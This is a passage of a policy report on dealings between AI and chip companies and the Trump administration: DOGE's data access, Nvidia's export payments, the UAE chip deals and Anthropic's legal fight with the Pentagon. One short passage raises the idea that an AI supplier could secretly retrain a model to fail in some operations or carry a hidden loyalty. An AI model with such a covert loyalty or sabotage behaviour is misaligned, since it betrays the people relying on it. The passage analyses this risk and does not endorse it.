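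In *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended a lower court's limits on DOGE's access to Social Security records on 6 June, while the case continued. The majority's brief order allowed the agency's DOGE team to have the records "in order for those members to do their work", but did not decide whether the access was lawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, objected that the government had never explained why the team needed unrestricted access to personal data, even when the lower court asked repeatedly. Whitehurst (2025), in *Supreme Court allows DOGE team to access Social Security systems*, reports that the Supreme Court also narrowed other orders that day that sought more transparency from DOGE.

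By then Musk had been out of government for a week and had quarrelled with Trump the day before. His departure ended none of the access DOGE had gained. The records were now available to a team that worked for Trump's administration and had no obligation to Musk.

The evidence about tax data is weaker. Bremmer wrote that reports suggested officials were combining confidential tax, immigration, health and Social Security records. He added that, "for all we know", xAI was training its models on them, but he offered no evidence that the company had received any records. If it had, Musk would have left government with data that his competitors could not buy.

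### The savings

DOGE originally aimed to cut $2 trillion, then lowered its target to $1 trillion. By the time it closed on schedule in July 2026, it claimed to have saved $215 billion (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*), about a tenth of the original target.

DOGE's itemised list of savings, the Wall of Receipts, covered only about half of the claimed total. In August 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the list. The list included $110 billion in claimed savings from contracts, grants and leases, but GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that many of these savings were impossible to check. DOGE had not followed its own stated method for most of the contract savings, and it had not published enough information for anyone to verify the method for 96% of the grant savings.

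The largest error the auditors highlighted was a claimed saving of $1.7 billion on a contract for computer services at more than 700 military clinics and hospitals. DOGE had picked the contract for termination, but nobody terminated or reduced it, so the government saved nothing. DOGE also overstated the savings from leases by more than $80 million. Of the 264 leases it listed, 108 were already being terminated before DOGE existed.

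The auditors found potential savings in some of the contracts they reviewed but gave no total of their own. They could not find out why DOGE had not explained the errors, because it did not answer their requests for information or interviews. Trump could therefore advertise the $215 billion even though Congress's auditor could not confirm even half of it.

### What Musk's companies gained

Some of what Musk's companies received looks like ordinary business. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose xAI to help develop AI for national security work, but it also chose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon's internal AI portal added Grok on 31 August 2026, but it added ChatGPT the same day and already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About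 3 million military and civilian workers can use the portal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*), which makes the Pentagon a valuable customer. But because it can compare three suppliers, it has not become dependent on Musk for chatbots.

In March 2025 the administration began to overhaul a $42.5 billion programme for rural internet connections, and The Guardian named Starlink as a likely beneficiary. Starlink's gain was still only a possibility, and satellite internet may well be a sensible choice for remote farms.

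The most troubling conflicts of interest involve federal investigations of Musk's companies. NBC News found in May 2025 that the Justice Department had dropped a case against SpaceX and that the Labor Department had cancelled a civil rights review of Tesla. In more than 40 other federal matters involving his companies, regulators had taken no public action for months. A law professor suggested that agencies might be moving slowly on purpose. The White House said officials would follow conflict-of-interest rules.

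It is documented that these matters stalled or ended, but the claim that somebody stalled them as a favour to Musk is an allegation. The administration's staff cuts across the government could also explain this, because an agency with fewer investigators finishes fewer investigations, including those into people the president dislikes. That explanation also raises concern, because Musk was leading the cuts and could have weakened his companies' regulators without mentioning his companies to anyone.

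The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, did conclude its case against Musk. It sued him in January 2025, days before Trump took office, for being late to disclose that he was buying shares in Twitter, the company he later renamed X. It alleged that the delay had cost other shareholders at least $150 million. In May 2026 it settled for a $1.5 million penalty, with no admission of wrongdoing and no repayment to the shareholders. Musk's lawyer called this a vindication. Whether or not Musk's friendship with Trump helped him with regulators, it had not stopped a jury in a separate case two months earlier from finding him liable for defrauding Twitter shareholders.

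The alliance was expensive for Musk even while it lasted. In April 2025 Tesla reported a 71% fall in profit, and he said he would spend less time on DOGE. He left the government on 29 May, the 130th day of Trump's term, which was about as long as his status allowed him to serve if he had worked every day.

### The quarrel of June 2025

Musk and Trump fell out over the president's main tax and spending bill, which Musk called a "disgusting abomination". On 5 June the argument became a public fight. Trump threatened to cut off the federal contracts of Musk's companies and said Musk had "lost his mind". Musk called for Trump's impeachment and announced that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Tesla lost about $152 billion in market value in one day.

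Musk and Trump had each threatened to use his exit option, but neither did. Musk withdrew his threat about Dragon within hours. Trump did not cancel the contracts wholesale, and the Pentagon made its award to xAI less than six weeks after the threats.

Carrying out either threat would have hurt the person who made it. NASA would have lost Dragon and had to buy seats from Russia, a purchase Trump would have had to explain. SpaceX would have lost an important customer and shown every other government that its services depended on Musk's mood. Some governments already knew this. Bremmer recalls that SpaceX supplied Starlink to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in 2022. Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

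The losses were nevertheless very unequal that day. Tesla's shareholders lost $152 billion without Trump cancelling anything, because investors sold on the possibility that the government would turn hostile. Musk could not threaten Trump in the same way, because the presidency has no share price and Trump's own party controlled the Congress that would have had to impeach him.

GIS Reports concluded that Musk had learned that "a partnership with power hinges on obedience". That is right about his job and influence, which Trump could withdraw at any time, but less convincing about the contracts. SpaceX kept flying after Musk openly disobeyed the president, because the government had come to depend on its rockets over years and could not replace them within a few months. An AI company whose models ran large parts of the state would have the same kind of protection. xAI was far from that position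 in 2025, and the Pentagon could have dropped Grok without much inconvenience.

On 5 July Musk announced a new party, the America Party, for "the 80 percent in the middle". He had money and 224 million followers on X, but some weeks later GIS Reports saw no sign that the party would ever appear on a ballot. By August, financial disclosures showed that Musk had given $5 million to a super PAC that supported Trump.

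### Musk's return

Musk and Trump appeared together in September 2025 at the memorial for Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. In May 2026 Musk travelled with Trump to a summit in Beijing, and in June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists him among the guests at a White House lunch on AI in September. On 8 October Trump gave him the National Medal of Science and called him a "national treasure".

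Musk had meanwhile become the largest spender in the midterm elections. Jeyaretnam cites a New York Times tally of $474 million between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, well above what Musk had spent to elect Trump. In an earlier count of $366 million, about three-quarters of the spending came after the beginning of July 2026.

Musk may have funded Republican campaigns partly to regain the president's favour. SpaceX was about to depend on public investors, and the sell-off in Tesla shares had shown him what another quarrel with the president might cost. But the thatnoisytrump.com post, after setting out the favourable treatment Musk's companies received, concludes that business interests do not explain the whole pattern. Musk had been promoting right-wing causes on X for years and might have paid for the campaigns anyway. The reconciliation also does not seem to have restored the old arrangement.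 Musk returned as a donor, a travelling companion and a supplier, but he had no teams inside the agencies, and DOGE's temporary organisation had closed without him in July 2026.

Democrats won control of Congress despite Musk's spending. On 18 November, Musk told a New York Times conference that he felt "pretty foolish" about the spending and was "not MAGA", the name for Trump's movement. Trump replied the next day that Musk was a friend with "very good intentions" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup*). He added that people who stray from the movement "don't do very well". Musk had reportedly been in China with Trump that week.

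In June 2025, Trump threatened Musk's companies over a disagreement about one bill. In November 2026, he gave Musk only a mild warning for publicly disavowing Trump's whole movement. One possible reason is that Trump had just lost Congress and had little to gain from making an enemy of the country's biggest political donor.

Musk may soon have more to fear from Trump's opponents. Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Yassamin Ansari, both Arizona Democrats, suggested that breaking with Trump's movement would not spare Musk an investigation when their party takes over in January 2027. Trump cannot stop a Democratic committee from subpoenaing Musk, and its members could ask Musk under oath who ordered the closure of USAID.

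## Chip exports to China and the United Arab Emirates

A president can withhold an export licence much more easily than Trump could have cancelled SpaceX's federal contracts. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and it needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell the powerful ones to Chinese customers. Nvidia bears most of the immediate cost of a refusal, which doesn't strand astronauts or shut down federal computer systems.

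The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets officials decide which technologies need a licence, attach conditions to licences, and suspend or revoke them. Officials can also impose a new requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. The act exempts most of these decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, so companies have few ways to appeal them. The president can overrule or dismiss the commerce secretary, which gives an executive who wants a licence good reason to win over the president in person.

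The security case for such controls is real. The United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022 to keep the chips from China's armed forces, and officials need some discretion to weigh military risks because the chips improve every year. But that discretion also lets a president ask for something in return for allowing exports.

### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, keeping its performance low enough to meet American export limits at the time. In April 2025 the administration told the company that the H20 now needed an export licence, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club only days earlier, but this evidently did not prevent the licence requirement.

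Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. The two men met again in August, and within days it emerged that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had persuaded him to accept less.

The reversal may have had causes other than Huang's persuasion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected it to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Other officials argued that Chinese developers would otherwise learn to build on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Either argument could justify licensing the H20, but neither explains the 15%. Giving the US Treasury a share of the price does not make a chip safer to sell to China.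 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

The deal brought in little money. Later in August 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government had not published any regulation implementing the 15% share. Beijing was also discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

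### The H200 and the 25% share

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. A year later, Huang told congressional investigators how he and Trump had negotiated the government's share of those sales. "President Trump started at 50 percent, and I thought 50 percent was too high," he said. He offered 15%, Trump decided on 25%, and Huang accepted. When the investigators asked about Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation of chips, he said the company would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of those sales too.

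The payments face two legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The administration responded by collecting the money through what is formally a tax on imports. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the chips enter the United States before going on to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive.

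Huang's testimony makes it harder to believe that the payment is a tariff. He told Congress about a payment in exchange for permission to export, at a rate he had negotiated with the president. A court might still accept it as a tariff, but someone would have to sue first. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff because it pays the money, but it wanted the deal. Almost anyone else would struggle to show that the payment had harmed them. A legal limit on what a president may charge companies is therefore weak when the company is willing to pay.

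The tariff goes to the Treasury, not to Trump. Nvidia also gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*. Huang acknowledged that the White House had asked for the company's support but said he did not know who had made the request. He said it was not Trump or, as far as he knew, Lutnick. Nobody has shown that the donation affected a licence, but the request was awkward for Nvidia because the same administration decides whether it may sell to one of its largest potential markets.

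Much of the relationship left no written record. Huang said he had spoken to Trump a handful of times in a year, usually by phone, and that he generally went somewhere private to take the calls. He routinely deleted text messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. If he did, investigators will find it difficult to establish what either man promised.

### What China was willing to buy

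The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the chips were H200s. The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and the committee pointed out that the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

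Far fewer chips arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the committee that the number shipped was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China also requires import licences. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, but each company had to keep most of the chips it had American permission to buy outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It also keeps China's AI founders under close control, so the buyers could not simply ignore its wishes.

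Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the US government's 25% share applied to all of those sales, it received about $600 million. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had not included any in its forecast. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth roughly $100 billion a year. He called the chance to compete there "a big gift", but Nvidia needed the Chinese government's approval as well as Trump's, and the Chinese government withheld it.

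The Commerce Department also tightened American policy on 16 November with a rule that restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. The rule closes a gap in the controls and is hard to explain as a favour to Nvidia. It also means that Nvidia needs the administration's permission for more sales.

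### Trump and Nvidia's board

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls.

Huang offered to come back, but the board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him. On Sunday 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the next day the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. Trump told CNBC that his intervention had been "very important" and that the board had done "what we wanted them to do". Asked whether he had called into the meeting, he said "basically, I was represented at the board". Huamani and Madhani (2026) also report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns.

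The board had commercial reasons to change its mind. Nvidia's shares had fallen by nearly half since their October peak, and they jumped 33% on the news. Musk and many employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return. OpenAI's board took Altman back within days in 2023 after a staff revolt, without help from a president. Nvidia's directors may have been about to give in to similar pressure.

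Still, the directors had already weighed Huang's offer and refused it. The administration then told them, as shareholders could not, that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and no security objection to him, while the inquiry into Megaspeed was still open. A board that depends on the Commerce Department for licences would also find it risky to reject the president's candidate. If Trump's account is right, Nvidia's board lost its freedom to choose the chief executive for at least one decision. That meets the second condition for an executive-state coalition more clearly than anything in the Stargate announcement, although Trump had an interest in exaggerating his influence.

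Some checks on Huang remained. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Nvidia had recently formed a board committee on national security and export controls and was continuing an independent investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Congress questioned him twice in the first week of December. Before the first session, the White House counsel's office emailed his lawyers to say that Trump did not plan to claim executive privilege, and urged Huang to be "thoughtful" in his answers.

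Trump has his own reasons to keep Huang in place. A collapse in Nvidia's shares would hurt millions of savers, and no other American company could quickly replace its chips. But Huang now owes Trump a good deal, possibly including his job. In the same week as the hearings, Trump said he had considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia, which would make it a shareholder in a company whose exports it licenses.

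### Sheikh Tahnoon's several jobs

In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed combines several of the roles that Trump and the American executives hold separately. He is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, Mohamed bin Zayed. He also chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and builds data centres, and MGX, an investment fund that was one of the first shareholders in Stargate. According to *U.S. Treasury Just Made Life Easier for the Spy Sheikh's Bank* (WLFireside, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump family's crypto business, he chairs the country's largest bank as well.

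Trump and Huang had to bargain, and either could disappoint the other. Tahnoon can discuss chips with American officials as a security adviser and then receive the chips as chairman of G42. He does not need to trust a business partner to keep a promise, because he controls the business. His brother could remove him, but that decision would be made within the ruling family. The Emirates' national council is largely advisory and could not dismiss him from his government or business posts.

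The definition of an executive-state coalition fits this case badly, because Tahnoon faced few checks at home that an alliance could weaken. The strongest check on his AI plans was the American licensing system. The Biden administration had limited chip sales to the Emirates, partly because of G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, but the administration still planned to cap the number of chips the country could buy.

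### The May 2025 agreement and Stargate UAE

Trump's administration withdrew Biden's chip export plan two days before Trump arrived in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating data centres in the UAE. In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep the chips from reaching China.

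G42 would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE, which the partners announced a week later, is to use 1 gigawatt of that capacity. G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

After the announcement, the Commerce Department still had to license the chips, and it did so in portions. In November 2025 it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of G42's yearly share under the reported agreement. Approving the chips gradually has a security benefit, because officials can check where the first ones went before they license more. It also means that the Emirates and G42 have to stay on good terms with Washington for as long as they want more chips.

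Musk reportedly tried to use that dependence against OpenAI. According to The Wall Street Journal, he learned shortly before Trump's trip that Altman would be in the Gulf and that OpenAI was working on a deal there, so he joined the trip. He warned G42 officials that Trump would not approve their plan unless it included xAI. If the report is accurate, a government adviser told a foreign company that an American export decision depended on including his own business. The White House reviewed the terms and went ahead without adding xAI to the project.

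### The investments in World Liberty Financial

The Trump family founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The buyer was to pay half up front, including $187 million to Trump family entities. G42's chief executive and another senior G42 figure joined World Liberty's board.

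In a second, larger transaction in the spring of 2025, MGX used USD1, a digital currency that World Liberty issues, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty holds reserves to back the currency and can earn interest on them, though it did not get to keep the $2 billion itself. At 4%, the interest would be about $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

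Trump said that he did not know about the $500 million investment and that his sons ran the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the deal and that the deal had nothing to do with chips. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

In June 2026 Senate Democrats alleged that the Emirates had received a series of favourable decisions after investing heavily in the Trump family's business (IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). The order of events gives their allegation limited support. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes renewed scrutiny in November of the investment's timing and the later approvals of Nvidia chips. But no public evidence shows that anyone offered chips in exchange for the money. The New York Times investigated the Binance transaction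 and the chip agreement together in 2025 and found no proof of an explicit trade.

The administration had other plausible reasons for the approvals. It wanted Gulf countries to build on American chips instead of Chinese ones, and the Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Saudi company Humain received permission to buy the same number of chips on the same day as G42, even though Saudi Arabia is not known to have bought a stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump family also earns money from property projects in Saudi Arabia.

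An explicit trade may not have been necessary. Tahnoon could reasonably expect that a large investment in the president's family business would not hurt his interests, and officials who knew about it would not need to be told to favor him. When Trump announced the chip agreement, Congress and the public did not know that the chairman of the company receiving the chips had backed the purchase of nearly half of a Trump family business. Whatever the motive, this secrecy did damage because it kept legislators from asking whether the family's income had affected the decision, or whether Trump needed their consent under the constitutional rule against officials accepting payments from foreign states.

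### Partners in more than one country

Through MGX, Tahnoon has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so he does not need to guess which of these competitors will win or which will be in favour in Washington.

The Emirates give Altman a better alternative to relying on the United States. OpenAI's rich partner there supplies land, electricity and capital, so OpenAI would suffer less than a purely American company if a future president held up its permits at home. The partnership also makes it harder for Washington to punish OpenAI, since doing so would upset an ally.

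This exit option is limited because the computers in Abu Dhabi run on Nvidia chips, which still need American export licences. A president who quarrelled with OpenAI could block further shipments to Stargate UAE as easily as a domestic permit. But the chips already installed would keep working for years in a country where American courts and police have no direct authority, and Tahnoon would have more say than Trump over who used them.

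## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Altman, Musk and Huang each wanted something from Trump and mostly kept on good terms with him to get it. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a demand from the Trump administration. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

### The contract and its two limits

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from 2025 they had a special version for national security work. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic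 a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

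In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's internal AI portal, and the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded drafts for three months. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude was too unreliable to kill people unsupervised. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

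In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. After that, Michael could not accept Anthropic's limits without making an exception to his boss's rule.

### The ultimatum

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

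Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The following afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump used his social network to announce the government-wide ban. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

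Hegseth then went further than Trump, declaring that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon and Google, both military contractors, so the order could have shut Anthropic down if enforced literally.

Agencies began to comply within hours. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

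On 2 March, Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and called the company hostile. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter designating Anthropic a supply chain risk arrived the same day. An official who believed that a company might sabotage American weapons would be unlikely to hurry to sign a contract with it. The designation looks at least partly like a way to pressure Anthropic in the negotiations.

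### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it had red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions about people. The first two were much like Anthropic's.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed mainly on what would happen if the law allowed one of these uses. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, its models would not independently direct weapons where law or policy required human control. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the policy changed. OpenAI put more trust in practical safeguards. It would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters on them and involve staff with security clearances. These safeguards had one advantage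 over Anthropic's terms, because a supplier that runs the system has some chance of noticing a forbidden use.

In a memo to staff that the press obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone. He had an obvious reason to disparage OpenAI, which had just taken the Pentagon's business from Anthropic.

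Other people were uneasy too. Many users deleted ChatGPT that weekend, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app store. Altman conceded that OpenAI had announced the deal too quickly, and within days the company and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in one of its lawsuits, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

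OpenAI also said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which makes it difficult to describe its agreement with the Pentagon as an executive-state coalition. OpenAI gained a customer and the Pentagon gained a replacement at a convenient time, but Hegseth imposed the punishment that made other suppliers more afraid to refuse.

### Who should decide what the military may do

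The government's case starts from the fact that nobody elected Amodei. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and a company that disagrees with a law can lobby to change it like anyone else. Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, adds that if a supplier of essential software keeps control over some lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure what the software will be available for.

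Two incidents made this worry more concrete. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use, and the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Still, an officer planning a raid could reasonably prefer a supplier that never asks how its product is used.

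People who fear that AI executives will become too powerful should take this argument seriously. When Musk refused to extend Starlink to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack, he made a military decision that no voter or legislature had authorized him to make. An AI company with a veto over individual operations would have much more of this kind of power.

Anthropic first argues that a supplier is ordinarily free to decide what to sell and on what terms, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Its more interesting argument is that limiting the military to "lawful" uses still permits too much. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Combining these into a profile of every citizen used to take far more analysts than any agency had, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. AI could do the work of those analysts,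 and the law would still allow it. For autonomous weapons, one of the main constraints is a Pentagon directive on human judgment, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

The officials who wanted to use Claude for surveillance would also be the first to decide whether that use was lawful. Once AI replaces the analysts who might have objected, the supplier's terms are among the few obstacles left inside the process.

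According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about principle. Anthropic might also have given up little by dropping the limits, since it had no way to check whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

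The government's argument is stronger against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations than against one that publishes two limits in advance. The Pentagon had accepted those limits since 2024 without calling them a security risk. If it could no longer accept them, it could simply have ended the contract.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The older law, section 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in California, where Lin heard the case. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review how the government uses it.

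On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Pentagon's technology chief replied that the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). The other designation, under the 2018 act, was still in force.

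On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Government lawyers also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties.

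On 8 April, however, three judges of the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during the United States' war with Iran. According to MeriTalk, the two preliminary rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

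The same three judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that good intentions make no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch, but reasoned that the military will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training.

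Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the act was about deception and sabotage, and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, whereas the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term. Evidence supports both findings. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But Amodei had talked about AI safety for years without being punished, and Hegseth acted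 only when Anthropic turned down his terms. The refusal probably lost Anthropic the contract, and the publicity probably made the government want to hurt it as well.

Katsas and Rao's point about future versions is serious. A company that could secretly retrain the model to fail in some operations could also give it a secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes. But this applies to every AI supplier, so replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok would leave the military with the same problem. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

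On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Vincent reported on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to fight Lin's decision, so the litigation could continue for years.

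### The government's legal tools

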